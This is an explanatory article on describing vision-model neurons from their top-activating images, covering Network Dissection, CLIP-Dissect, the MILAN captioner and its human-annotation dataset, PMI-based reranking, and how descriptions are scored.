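# Describing vision neurons by captioning their top-activating images

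## Units, top-activating images and what a description claims

A vision model is a neural network that takes an image and computes an output, such as the name of the object shown or a set of vectors for a language model to use. It contains thousands of small components, each of which produces a number, or a grid of numbers, for every image. To find out what one component does, a researcher can gather the images on which its value is highest and write down what they have in common. Oikarinen and Weng (2022) write in *CLIP-Dissect* that this manual inspection can give good explanations but takes a great deal of effort. From 2017 on, several groups automated the process, first with labelled image collections and later with models that write sentences.

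The automated methods all run a collection of images through the model, pick the ones that activate the component most, and describe them with a phrase. Readers tend to take the phrase as a fact about the component, although it is often based on only five or fifteen images.

### Units and activation maps

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit as any part of a network that can have its own meaning and that yields a single number for an input. This includes neurons, channels of convolutional networks and directions in activation space, but excludes larger parts such as transformer attention heads.

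In a convolutional network, a layer slides small filters over its input. At every position, a filter computes one number, which is high where the local pattern fits the filter's weights and low elsewhere. The grid of these numbers is an activation map. A layer has many filters, so its output is a stack of activation maps. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) writes this stack as an array of size C′ × H′ × W′, with C′ channels that each have H′ rows and W′ columns. Each channel is one unit. Many papers call a unit a neuron, though it is the same computation repeated at every position. The fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, has 256 units.

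A vision transformer instead cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector (its embedding) and passes the vectors through layers in which the patches exchange information. A unit here is one component of the vector at a chosen layer. Each patch has its own value for that component, and arranging the values by patch position again gives an activation map. Many transformers also carry one extra vector that represents the whole image. A unit read from that vector has one value per image and no map to show where in the image it was active.

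Both kinds of unit have a drawback for anyone who wants to describe them: a single neuron may activate on several unrelated things, a property known as polysemanticity. A common explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons and therefore spread the concepts over overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to pull them apart. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, write its two steps for a patch embedding e as

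z = σ(W_enc(e − b_pre) + b_enc)

ê = W_dec z + b_pre

The encoder multiplies the embedding by a learned matrix, shifts it by learned offsets and applies a non-linear function σ. The resulting code z has many more entries than e. The decoder rebuilds the embedding from z as ê. Training pushes ê towards e while keeping almost all entries of z at zero for each patch. Each entry of z is the activation of one dictionary feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. Since every patch gets its own code, a dictionary feature has an activation map just as a channel does. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, trained SAEs with 8,192 features on the image encoders of two models, one of which produces 4,096 positions per image and the other 256. It is still unclear whether dictionary features are easier to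 describe than ordinary neurons, and Chiaburu and colleagues list published results on both sides.

### From a probe dataset to an exemplar set

The probe dataset is the set of images that a researcher runs through the model. These images do not need labels and do not have to come from the model's training data. For each image, the researcher records the unit's activation map and reduces it to one number, either its mean or its maximum over positions. The researcher then ranks the images by this number and keeps the top k. These k images form the exemplar set, and they are usually marked to show where the unit was active.

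The choice between mean and maximum activation can determine which images anyone looks at. In an invented example, a unit has a 3-by-3 activation map and the probe dataset contains two images.

| Image | Top row | Middle row | Bottom row | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a street with one small traffic light | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 9, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 9 |
| B: a brick wall | 3, 4, 3 | 2, 3, 2 | 3, 4, 3 | 3 | 4 |

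Ranking by the maximum puts the street first, while ranking by the mean puts the wall first. With k = 1, the two rules therefore select different images, and the resulting descriptions are unrelated. In general, the mean favours images with moderate activity everywhere, and the maximum favours images with one strong spot. Ranking by the mean can therefore give a unit that detects small things an exemplar set of textures.

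Most methods in this field nevertheless use the mean. Oikarinen and Weng use it by default and switch to the maximum for one comparison with human annotations. In one study, Chiaburu and colleagues select the top ten images for a feature by the average over patches, but take the maximum when other metrics need a single code for a whole image. The number of images also varies (Ferrando and colleagues keep five), as does the probe dataset, which limits the images available as exemplars.

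A threshold turns the activation map into a mask by counting positions at or above it as active. In the example, with a threshold of 4, the mask of the street has one cell and the mask of the wall has two. The map is much coarser than the image, so the method stretches it to the image's size, which leaves the mask with a rough outline. Most values of a dictionary feature are exactly zero, so Ferrando and colleagues can use a simpler rule and count every position with a value above zero as active.

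A mask marks where a unit's activation is high, but not everything the activation depends on. For example, one unit shown in the 2022 paper on MILAN, a description system, activates on patches of grass near animals but not on grass without them. Its mask covers grass, so someone who saw only the pixels inside the mask might not realize that the animals matter.

### Network Dissection and its fixed list

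The first automated method compared masks with labels and wrote no sentences at all. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, put together Broden, a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, most of them drawn pixel by pixel. The concepts include objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. For each unit they set the threshold so that only 0.5% of its values, over all positions and images, lay above it. Then they measured how well the unit's mask M overlapped with the labelled region L of each concept:

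IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one, with each count summed over the dataset. It is 1 when the two regions coincide and 0 when they share no pixels. Each unit was labeled with the concept that had the highest IoU, provided the value exceeded a low threshold of 0.04.

To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed raters 15 top images per unit with the active regions highlighted and asked whether the label described most of them. They included only units that people could interpret. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels that people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Bau and colleagues attributed the 37% figure to Broden, whose colours and textures did not cover what these early units respond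 to. A unit whose concept is missing from Broden scores badly, and adding a concept requires a new round of labelling.

CLIP-Dissect removed the need for pixel labels. It uses CLIP, a pair of encoders that give an image and a fitting text similar vectors, to match each unit to one of the 20,000 most common English words. This list is much longer than before, but it still limits the possible descriptions, and a single word can't express a concept like "grass near animals".

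### Three ways to put an exemplar set into words

Free-text descriptions remove the need for the list, and there are three established ways to produce them. The first, MILAN, comes from *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) and uses a captioner trained on people's descriptions of what the regions in an exemplar set have in common. Each set holds 15 images, with the threshold at the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. The captioner takes in all the regions of a set together and writes one phrase for them. Its vocabulary comes from the people who supplied the training data, so it is a poor fit for a model whose units respond to things those people never had to describe.

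Ordinary captioners handle one image at a time, so a pipeline can caption each top image separately and ask a language model to summarize what the captions share. Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) do this in their system Describe-and-Dissect, presented in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*. Chiaburu and colleagues divide each image into a grid, caption every cell and give the language model each caption with the unit's activation in that cell, on a scale from 0 to 10. The language model can then give more weight to captions from active cells. In both methods, the language model works from text alone, so it cannot recover a stripe pattern or a colour that the captioner left out.

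A vision-language model (VLM) can write the description directly from the images, with no intermediate text. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses GPT-4o as the explainer and, for a visual neuron, gives it the top images modulated by the unit's activations. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) uses prompts that set the model quite different tasks. In one, the model sees each image paired with an overlay that is redder where activation is higher, and must name the visual property that the overlays consistently highlight. In another, it sees top images and low-activating ones, and must name the property that distinguishes the two groups. Both answers must fit the top images, but only the second must also exclude the low-activating ones.

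### "These images share X" and "this unit responds to X"

The label "cat" on a unit can mean two things. It can mean that the images in the exemplar set all contain cats, which anyone can verify by looking at them. It can also mean that the unit responds to cats, so that its activation is high for images with a cat and low for images without one, including images outside the exemplar set. Oikarinen and colleagues take the second meaning as the goal of an explanation. In their view, a reader should be able to tell from an explanation which inputs produce a high activation and which do not.

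The first claim can be true while the second is false. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend et al., 2026) gives the example of a unit that encodes cartons. Cats like to sit in cartons, so the top images are full of cats, and a method that uses only those images may label the unit "cat". It may likewise label a spiderweb unit "spider". Adding more top images would not help, because they would also show cats in cartons. A picture of a cat on a sofa would help, but the exemplar set leaves it out because the unit is inactive on it.

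Even without a companion object, a set of top images fits several descriptions of different breadth. Oikarinen and colleagues give an example with six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit activates on the dogs and the cat, so the right description is "pet". Recall is the share of activating images that the description fits. Precision is the share of images fitting the description that activate the unit.

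| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Someone who sees only the three activating images can compute a description's recall but nothing else. "Animal" and "pet" have the same recall, since both fit all three images. The bear, the monkey and the flamingo rule out "animal" because they are animals that don't activate the unit.

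Top images also cover only a narrow part of a unit's activation range. Oikarinen and Weng drew random samples from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% of images for the units that their method rated as most interpretable. The descriptions mostly fitted the top 0.1%. In the wider samples, many images were only slightly related to the description, although colours and other simple properties held up better. They point out that this is partly because the dataset has too few matching images. The validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has 50 images for each of 1,000 classes. Its top 1% is therefore 500 images, and even for a perfect detector of one class, 450 of them would show something else. Still, a unit that activates substantially on those other images responds to more than its description covers.

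In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) study units whose activation rises when a concept is absent, which top images are bound to misrepresent. Such a unit needs a negative connection to an earlier unit that detects the concept, plus a source of positive input, such as another concept. It then activates on "this and not that", so its top images show "this" and leave out "that". Hesse and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a small hand-built network that had an output for rightward motion, suppressed by leftward motion. The highest-activating patches showed the rightward motion but not the suppression. A hand-built network only proves that the case is possible, but they report that classifiers trained on ImageNet also use absences, for example treating the absence of other breeds' snouts as evidence for an Irish setter.

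Ferrando and colleagues criticize explanations from top images as correlational. To get from the first claim to the second, one has to vary X and measure the unit's response, or at least test the description on images chosen without regard to the unit's activation. Even when well tested, the second claim covers only what activates the unit, not what later layers do with the activation.

### How researchers score a description

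Scores differ in which of the two claims they test. BERTScore compares two texts by matching each word of one with the most similar word of the other, using the vectors that the language model BERT assigns to words in context to measure similarity. Hernandez and colleagues use it to compare MILAN's descriptions with human descriptions of the same exemplar sets, so a high score means that MILAN's description resembles one by a person who saw the same top images.

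In a human rating, people look at top images and judge whether a description fits them. This measures the same thing as the recall column in the pet example, but with raters in place of labels. Such ratings are also noisy. When Oikarinen and Weng had raters judge descriptions on a five-point scale, their method's descriptions averaged 3.57, and words drawn at random from the list still averaged 2.61.

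IoU can also test free-text descriptions. A segmentation model receives the description and marks the matching region in an image, and the score is the IoU of that region and the unit's mask. If the mask covers two cells, the region covers three and they share one, the IoU is 1/4. Ferrando and colleagues average this score over the top images from a fresh set of photographs. This tests whether the description names the right part of the picture, which would catch many of the cats in cartons, but it leaves out all images where X is present and the unit is inactive.

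The CLIP score is the average cosine similarity between CLIP's vector for the description and its vectors for the top images, with everything outside the mask hidden. It also tests only the first claim.

Generated images come closer to testing the second claim. A diffusion model, which makes pictures from text, draws a batch of images from the description, and the researcher runs them through the subject model. The mean activation on the batch shows whether new images of X activate the unit. Some papers divide it by the unit's highest activation on the probe dataset to make units comparable. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen generated image activates the unit more than a randomly chosen real one, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. Both scores can mislead, because a diffusion model asked for a spiderweb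 may well add a spider, and the unit may be responding to the spider. Oikarinen and colleagues also put 18 metrics through two sanity checks. One deletes half of a correct set of concept labels, the other adds wrong labels, and each tests whether the score drops. AUC (the same quantity as AUROC), the difference in mean activation and recall each failed at least one check. Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, F1 and IoU (here, overlap over a whole dataset rather than only the top images) passed both.

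F1 combines precision and recall into one number, 2PR / (P + R), which is high only if both are high. To score a description, one predicts from the text alone which held-out images activate the unit and compares the predictions with the recorded activations. In the pet example, "dog" gets 0.8, "animal" 0.67, "cat" 0.5 and "pet" 1. Of these scores, F1 is the most direct test of the second claim, but it takes the most work to compute because a person or model has to judge whether the description applies to each held-out image. If a model does the judging, its mistakes count against the description.

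## MILAN: human descriptions of image regions and the model trained on them

Hernandez and colleagues collected their own dataset, MILANNOTATIONS, to train MILAN's captioner, because a captioner learns to write the kind of sentence that its training data contains. The usual captioning datasets, such as MSCOCO and Conceptual Captions, pair a single photograph with a sentence about the whole scene. A description of a unit has to cover parts of fifteen photographs at once, and those parts may share only a colour or the direction of an edge. For example, a unit may respond to the horizontal line of a kerb, which somebody captioning a street scene would hardly mention.

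### Twenty thousand units, three workers each

The image regions come from real units in seven vision models, so that the training data resembles what the captioner has to describe later. Six of the models are two versions each of AlexNet, ResNet152 (a much deeper convolutional classifier) and BigGAN (a convolutional network that generates images). In each pair, one version was trained on ImageNet and the other on Places365, a dataset of photographs labeled by scene type. BigGAN takes no images as input, so its exemplar sets consist of pictures it generated. The seventh model is DINO, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet photographs without their labels. The training data covers only the first 100 units in each of 12 DINO layers.

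The layer-by-layer counts in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* add up to 20,272 units, or 60,816 descriptions at three per unit. The paper's project page instead gives 17,000 units and nearly 60,000 descriptions. At three per unit, 17,000 units would have only 51,000 descriptions, so the paper's count is probably the better one.

The mask threshold is the 99th percentile of a unit's values over all images and positions, so 1% of the values lie above it, twice the share in Network Dissection. The share is usually larger on the top images, where the unit's high values are concentrated.

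Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, saw the 15 images for one unit with the active regions highlighted. The instruction was: "In one sentence, summarize everything shown inside the highlighted regions in the images." Workers were also told that the regions might all show the same thing or several different things. They were told not to mention the highlighting, presumably because the captioner would otherwise have learned to mention it too.

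Under this instruction, annotators can summarize everything shown by listing it, although elsewhere in the paper Hernandez and colleagues describe the task as stating what the regions have in common. One AlexNet unit has the annotation "yellow and green animals, food, instruments, and objects", and another has "heads and balloons". A list suits a polysemantic unit, which has no common property to name. But if the second unit responds to anything round, "heads and balloons" leaves out the property its regions share. The annotation alone doesn't show whether the unit is polysemantic or responds to roundness.

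Workers needed at least 100 approved tasks, an acceptance rate of at least 95% and a pass in a short test. In the test, they chose the most descriptive caption for each of two hand-picked units from VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier that is not among the seven models. This shows whether someone understands the task, but not whether they write good descriptions themselves. Workers were paid $0.08 per description. In early trials a description took about 30 seconds, so the pay came to about $9.60 an hour, more than the US federal minimum wage. At that rate the whole dataset would have cost about $4,900 before fees and taken about 500 hours of work.

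Thirty seconds for 15 images is two seconds per image, including typing. That is enough to recognize dog noses, but hardly enough to notice that every patch of grass has an animal next to it. Bai and colleagues later paid the same amount for a rating task and required workers to have a stronger record (an approval rate above 98% and more than 10,000 approved tasks). They still discarded over a quarter of the responses, because the worker had picked as best a description to which they had not given their highest rating. Hernandez and colleagues report no comparable check on the answers themselves.

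### How far the annotators agreed

Hernandez and colleagues used BERTScore to measure how similar the three descriptions of each unit are, and report one average per network, between 0.17 and 0.27. Two identical texts score 1. Raw BERTScores rarely fall below 0.8 even for unrelated English sentences, so these values presumably come from the rescaled version, in which unrelated sentences score about 0. On that scale, two people who looked at the same 15 images usually wrote quite different sentences.

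The table shows the agreement for each network and the share of adjectives and nouns among all words in the descriptions. "Near" is the layer closest to the image and "far" is the layer farthest from it. Because BigGAN generates images, its last layer is the one closest to the image.

| Network and dataset | Units | Agreement | Adjectives, near / far | Nouns, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 1,152 | .25 | 24.3% / 10.2% | 37.5% / 46.0% |
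| AlexNet, Places365 | 1,376 | .27 | 26.8% / 17.6% | 38.4% / 45.8% |
| ResNet152, ImageNet | 3,904 | .21 | 11.8% / 8.6% | 43.8% / 47.8% |
| ResNet152, Places365 | 3,904 | .17 | 11.1% / 5.5% | 47.3% / 46.3% |
| BigGAN, ImageNet | 3,744 | .26 | 22.8% / 7.8% | 53.6% / 52.4% |
| BigGAN, Places365 | 4,992 | .24 | 13.5% / 5.4% | 46.7% / 53.3% |
| DINO, ImageNet | 1,200 | .23 | 12.7% / 9.4% | 45.7% / 52.4% |

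Workers may disagree even when they are careful. For one unit in the last residual layer of ResNet152, the three annotations appear to be "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". The first worker listed what was there, the second named a shape, and the third may have described the most striking pictures. The first two descriptions can both be true of the same images, but as claims about the unit, all three are very different. For example, a flagpole should activate a detector of long, thin objects but not a detector of brown snakes. The averages also don't show whether workers differed a little on every unit or a great deal on some. Hernandez and colleagues collected descriptions for every unit in the layers they chose from the convolutional networks, whereas Bau and colleagues left units that people couldn't interpret out of their rating study.

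The adjective columns suggest that the descriptions nevertheless carry some information about the units. The share of adjectives falls between the layer nearest the image and the farthest one in all seven networks, whereas pure noise would not change with depth. The share of nouns rises in five networks and drops by about one percentage point in the other two. Hernandez and colleagues think this may be because units near the image respond to simple visual properties and units far from it respond to objects and scenes. Part of the effect may also arise because regions from a layer near the image can be very small, and a tiny piece of a photograph offers little to describe besides colour and line, whichever unit selected it.

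Bai and colleagues found a more serious problem when they tried to use MILANNOTATIONS as a set of correct answers. They scored descriptions by their textual similarity to the human ones, and giving every unit the single word "depictions" scored better than any real method. They attribute this to noisy annotations and disagreement among annotators. A specific description scores high only if the worker happened to name the same thing, while a generic word is moderately similar to almost everything. They conclude that the dataset is unreliable as ground truth for comparing methods.

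That is a strong objection to any similarity score computed on these annotations, including MILAN's own test scores. It is a weaker objection to using the dataset for training, because a captioner that learns from 60,000 sentences can average out some of their individual oddities. The resulting descriptions may be rather plain. On units outside its training data, MILAN's descriptions average 2.7 words, compared with 4.5 for the human ones. They use 1,002 distinct words, compared with 4,597, and have about twice the share of adjectives. How MILAN picks its final description also affects these numbers, so they can't be attributed to the annotations alone.

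*DeViL* (2023), which presents a system for translating a vision model's features into text, compares three captioners trained on MILANNOTATIONS. Their average BERTScores against the human descriptions were .362 for MILAN, .381 for ClipCap (a captioner designed for ordinary images), and .382 for DeViL. The gaps may be small because noise in the annotations limits how well any captioner can score. BERTScore may also be too insensitive to show the differences, since DeViL's lead over ClipCap was clearer on the other language metrics.

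*CoSy* (2024), a paper on evaluating textual explanations of neurons, criticizes MILAN's dependence on this dataset. All seven models were trained on ImageNet or Places365, so the annotations cover everyday photographs and BigGAN's imitations of them. Even within that range, MILAN misses some concepts. A worker described one BigGAN unit as "sea life", but MILAN produced "Similar color patterns", which Hernandez and colleagues class as a vague description of a concept missing from the training set. Describing neurons in a model trained on X-rays would probably require new annotations from people who can read X-rays.

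### From fifteen masked images to one sentence

The captioner estimates p(d | E), the probability that a person would describe the exemplar set E with the words d. A second model estimates how probable d is regardless of the unit, which MILAN uses when choosing its final description. Hernandez and colleagues built the captioner from Show, Attend and Tell, a single-image captioner that Xu and colleagues published in 2015.

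Show, Attend and Tell has an encoder, typically an image classifier, and a decoder that writes the caption word by word. The encoder's last convolutional layer outputs a grid of feature vectors, one per position. The decoder is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that carries a running state from one word to the next. Before each word, the decoder computes a weight for every position, takes the weighted sum of the feature vectors, and predicts the next word from that sum and the previous word. This weighting, called attention, lets the decoder use one part of the picture for "dog" and another for "ball".

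Hernandez and colleagues left the decoder as it was and changed what goes into it:

1. ResNet101, an ImageNet classifier whose weights stay fixed, processes the whole image x_j. The captioner keeps the activation maps g of five layers: the first convolutional layer and the four residual layers, with 64, 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels.
2. Bilinear interpolation resizes the mask m_j to the grid of each layer. Cells on the edge of the active region can get a weight between 0 and 1.
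3. In each channel c, the captioner multiplies the value at every position p by the mask's weight there and adds up the products: pool_c = Σ_p m_j(p) · g_c(p).
4. The sums from all five layers, joined end to end, form one vector v_j of 64 + 256 + 512 + 1,024 + 2,048 = 3,904 numbers. (ResNet152 has layers of the same widths, which is why each version of it supplied 3,904 units.)
5. The LSTM attends over the 15 vectors v_1 to v_15 and writes a description of at most 15 steps, roughly one word each.

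In an invented example of the third step, a channel has the values 0, 2, 0 in the top row, 1, 6, 1 in the middle row and 0, 4, 0 in the bottom row. The resized mask is 1 at the centre, 0.5 directly below it and 0 elsewhere. The pooled value is 1 × 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 8, and the sum without the mask would be 14.

The captioner can describe a set of images because it uses one vector per image, whereas the original used one per position. The decoder starts from the mean of all 15 vectors and can take "poles" from some images and "birds" from others. The captioner uses five layers because units respond to very different kinds of things. The last layer of a classifier mainly represents what distinguishes object classes, while earlier layers represent colours, edges and textures in more detail. With the last layer alone, the captioner would have little information for describing a unit that responds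 to blue. The mask marks which part of each image to describe.

Pooling also discards where in the region something was, because it sums over positions. The captioner does not divide this sum by the area of the mask, so a large region gives larger numbers than a small one with the same content. From the subject model, the captioner receives only the choice of images and their masks, not the model's own features or how far the unit's activation was above the threshold. MILAN can therefore describe units in any model for which someone can produce images and masks, including a transformer.

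Only the decoder learns during training, which raises the probability it assigns to each next word of the human descriptions. Training stops when BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, has not improved for four passes on a held-out tenth of the data. Hernandez and colleagues also kept a penalty from Show, Attend and Tell:

λ Σ_j (1 − Σ_t α_tj)², with λ = 1

Here α_tj is the decoder's weight on image j when it writes word t. The weights for each word add up to 1, so the weights for a five-word description add up to 5, and the penalty is smallest when each of the 15 images gets a third. In the original captioner, this penalty discourages the decoder from ignoring parts of a picture, and in MILAN it discourages the decoder from describing only three or four memorable images.

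### How the surroundings get past the mask

MILAN applies the mask only after ResNet101 has processed the complete image. The mask removes the feature values at positions outside the active region, but the values inside it already depend on pixels beyond its edge. In ResNet101's first convolutional layer, each value depends on a patch of only 7 by 7 pixels, so pixels outside the region have little effect. In the last residual layer, which supplies 2,048 of the 3,904 numbers in each vector, each value depends in principle on the entire image, although nearby pixels usually have the most influence. This layer also has a coarse grid of 7 by 7 cells for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, so a cell on the edge of the region includes some of the surroundings.

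A captioner of this design can therefore describe things that the mask excludes. Hernandez and colleagues did not test this directly, but they seem to have accepted some of it deliberately. They write that the description should rest strictly on the highlighted regions, but a few lines later they write that the features should focus mostly, though not exclusively, on those regions.

Some of MILAN's better descriptions may even depend on the leak. For the unit that activates on grass near animals, the captioner can mention the animals only if the features of the grass contain some information about them. The same goes for "the area on top of the line", which locates the region by something next to it.

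In other cases MILAN describes the surroundings instead of the region. For one DINO unit, a worker wrote "the crowd" and MILAN produced "Athletes". Hernandez and colleagues present this as a case where MILAN mistook the context for the highlighted regions. The order of the steps is a plausible cause of this contextual bias. Spectators at a match sit close to players, so the features at the spectators' positions can contain evidence of the players. ResNet101 may add to the bias because it learned to recognize ImageNet's classes, which include a baseball player but no crowd.

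The captioner may instead have confused one group of people with another, or the training descriptions may have mentioned athletes more often than crowds. To test whether the surroundings caused the error, one could blank everything outside the mask before ResNet101 processes the image and check whether MILAN still produces "Athletes". Hernandez and colleagues don't report such a test, or how often MILAN describes the context by mistake. Always blanking the surroundings this way would keep the players out of the description of the crowd, but it would also keep the animals out of the description of the grass.

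## MILAN: choosing a description by mutual information

Given an exemplar set E, MILAN's captioner can assign a probability p(d | E) to any description d, but MILAN must still choose one description as the unit's label. Image captioning systems usually choose the most probable one. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* instead proposes choosing based on how much more probable a description becomes once the exemplar set is known.

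### Why the most probable description tends to be vague

Suppose a unit activates on grass near animals. Workers who notice this could write "grass near animals", "grass next to cows" or "a field with animals in it", so the captioner divides the probability of one idea among many wordings. Workers who notice less will mostly write "animals" or "grass". One of these vague words can then be the most probable single description, even if most workers would have been more specific. Short descriptions also have an advantage, because a description's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, so each added word lowers it.

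The captioner also gives a high probability to all-purpose phrases when the image features are uninformative, because its estimates then stay close to the frequencies in its training data. A phrase like "colored objects" is common there because it suits so many units. Such a description is seldom wrong but hardly distinguishes one unit from another.

The remedy is to compare p(d | E) with p(d), the probability that a person would use the description for any unit at all. On a log scale, the comparison is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the description and the exemplar set:

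pmi(d; E) = log [ p(d, E) / (p(d) p(E)) ] = log p(d | E) − log p(d)

By Bayes' rule, the PMI also equals log p(E | d) − log p(E). Since p(E) is the same for every candidate description of a unit, the description with the highest PMI is the one that makes the exemplar set E most probable. "Grass near animals" fits fewer exemplar sets than "animals" does, so it gives each set it fits a higher probability.

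MILAN estimates p(d) with a second LSTM, which Hernandez and colleagues trained only on the text of MILANNOTATIONS. A description therefore counts as common if the workers often used it to describe units, even if it is rare in English.

In an invented example, log p(d | E) is −2 for "animals" and −3 for "grass near animals", or about 14% and 5%. Over all units, log p(d) is −3 and −9 respectively, or about 5% and 0.01%. Given the exemplar set, "animals" is about 2.7 times (e¹) as probable as usual, and "grass near animals" is about 400 times (e⁶) as probable. "Animals" is still the more probable description, but "grass near animals" has the higher PMI, 6 against 1.

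### The weight λ

Maximizing PMI directly tends to produce disfluent text. Hernandez and colleagues explain that the term −log p(d) discourages common function words such as "the". More generally, both models assign low probability to ungrammatical text, and the subtraction cancels most of this effect. If the ungrammatical phrase "grass animals animals" has a log-probability of −12 given the exemplar set and −19 in general, its PMI is 7, which is higher than the PMI of "grass near animals".

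They therefore subtract only a part of the second term:

wpmi(d) = log p(d | E) − λ log p(d), with λ = 0.2

| λ | "animals" | "grass near animals" | "grass animals animals" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −3 | −12 |
| 1/6 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −8.8 |
| 0.2 | −1.4 | −1.2 | −8.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 7 |

At λ = 0, "animals" scores highest. The first two descriptions swap order at λ = 1/6, where −2 + 3λ = −3 + 9λ, so at λ = 0.2 "grass near animals" scores highest by a small margin. The garbled string scores highest only when λ is close to 1.

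The weighted score can also be written as (1 − λ) log p(d | E) + λ pmi(d; E). With λ = 0.2, the captioner's log probability has a weight of 0.8 and PMI has a weight of 0.2, so the correction is fairly mild. In the example, "grass near animals" would lose again if its log p(d | E) were −3.3 instead of −3.

Short descriptions also keep much of their advantage after the correction. Ignoring the marker that ends a description, adding a word raises the weighted score only if the word's probability given the images exceeds its general probability raised to the power of 0.2. A word with a general probability of 1 in 1,000 needs a probability of about 25% given the images, whereas under pure PMI anything above 1 in 1,000 would be enough. This may partly explain why MILAN's descriptions are so much shorter than the human ones.

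Hernandez and colleagues took the weight λ from *Towards Unique and Informative Captioning of Images* (2020), which reranked captions of single photographs by mutual information to make them more specific to their image. Researchers had earlier used similar reranking in speech recognition, machine translation and dialogue systems. Hernandez and colleagues set λ to 0.2 in all their experiments and don't report scores for other values.

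CLIP-Dissect also uses weighted PMI, but computes it from CLIP's similarity scores for a fixed list of words. Since single words can't be disfluent, Oikarinen and Weng can subtract much more of log p(d). They use λ = 0.6 in one version of their score and λ = 1 in the version they recommend. They also estimate p(d) differently, by averaging a word's probability over the exemplar sets of the other units in the layer.

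### Reranking a beam of fifty

MILAN can't compute the weighted score for every possible string, so it first collects candidates by beam search. The captioner extends partial descriptions one word at a time and keeps the 50 most probable at each step. Of the 50 descriptions left at the end, the one with the highest weighted score becomes the label.

The search uses p(d | E) alone, so the PMI term affects only the choice among strings that are already fairly probable under the captioner. This is a second safeguard against garbled text, because a string like "Grass animals animals", with a probability of about 6 in a million, would be unlikely to get into the beam.

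Reranking also can't recover a good description that the beam never contained. Any description with a probability above 2% is certain to stay in the beam, because at most 50 mutually exclusive strings can have a probability of 2% or more, and the beginning of a description is always at least as probable as the whole. But even a good description of six or seven words will often have a probability below 2%, so it could be dropped. Beams also tend to fill up with variants of the same phrase. If all 50 candidates for the grass unit are about animals, reranking can't select a description of grass at any value of λ.

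### Tests against human descriptions

To test MILAN on a new network, Hernandez and colleagues trained it on six of the seven annotated networks and had it describe the units of the seventh. They held out each of the four classifiers in turn and used BERTScore to compare MILAN's descriptions with the human ones. They also tested three baselines: the captioner's most probable description, without the PMI term; a version of Network Dissection that gets its labels from segmentation models; and Compositional Explanations, a method by Mu and Andreas that labels a unit with a logical formula such as "water AND NOT blue".

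| Held-out network | Compositional Explanations | Network Dissection | Most probable description | MILAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | .01 | .24 | .34 | .38 |
| AlexNet, Places365 | .02 | .21 | .31 | .37 |
| ResNet152, ImageNet | .01 | .25 | .27 | .35 |
| ResNet152, Places365 | .03 | .22 | .30 | .31 |

MILAN has the highest score on all four networks, and the PMI term adds between .01 and .08. The smallest gain, from .30 to .31, is on the ResNet152 trained on Places365. Hernandez and colleagues report single values without a measure of variation, so this gain may well be noise. Annotators also agreed least on this network, and choosing the more specific of two descriptions helps the score little if the three annotators each named something different.

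The comparison with the two older methods is less informative than it looks. MILAN learned to write from workers doing the same task under the same instructions, so its wording resembles theirs. Network Dissection produces one word from a segmentation vocabulary, which excluded textures in this test. Compositional Explanations produces formulas, which don't resemble the workers' sentences at all, and Hernandez and colleagues attribute its low scores to the complexity of those formulas and its smaller vocabulary. A score of .01 is therefore weak evidence that a formula describes its unit incorrectly.

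It is also odd that MILAN's descriptions resemble the human ones more than the human ones resemble each other. On these four networks, agreement among the annotators was .17 to .27, while MILAN scored .31 to .38. The two scores may be computed differently, since BERTScore can take the best match when there are several reference texts. A short, plain description may also be moderately similar to all three human ones, which would fit what Bai and colleagues found when they gave every unit the label "depictions".

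Other tests left out a whole architecture, image dataset or task.

| Trained on | Tested on | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet152 | .28 |
| ResNet152 | AlexNet | .35 |
| Convolutional networks | DINO (vision transformer) | .34 |
| ImageNet networks | Places365 networks | .30 |
| Places365 networks | ImageNet networks | .33 |
| Classifiers | BigGAN | .34 |
| BigGAN | Classifiers | .27 |

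For comparison, Hernandez and colleagues trained on 90% of a single network's units and tested on the remaining 10%, which gave scores between .28 and .52. The two BigGAN networks scored highest, at .49 and .52, but dropped to .34 when the captioner was trained only on classifiers. That is a considerable loss, although Hernandez and colleagues consider this the easier direction because the reverse scored .27. On the ResNet152 trained on Places365, training on the network's own units gave .28, slightly less than the .31 from training on the six other networks. The amount of training data may therefore matter as much as its source. None of the transfer tests includes the captioner without the PMI term, so they don't show whether the gain from reranking also transfers.

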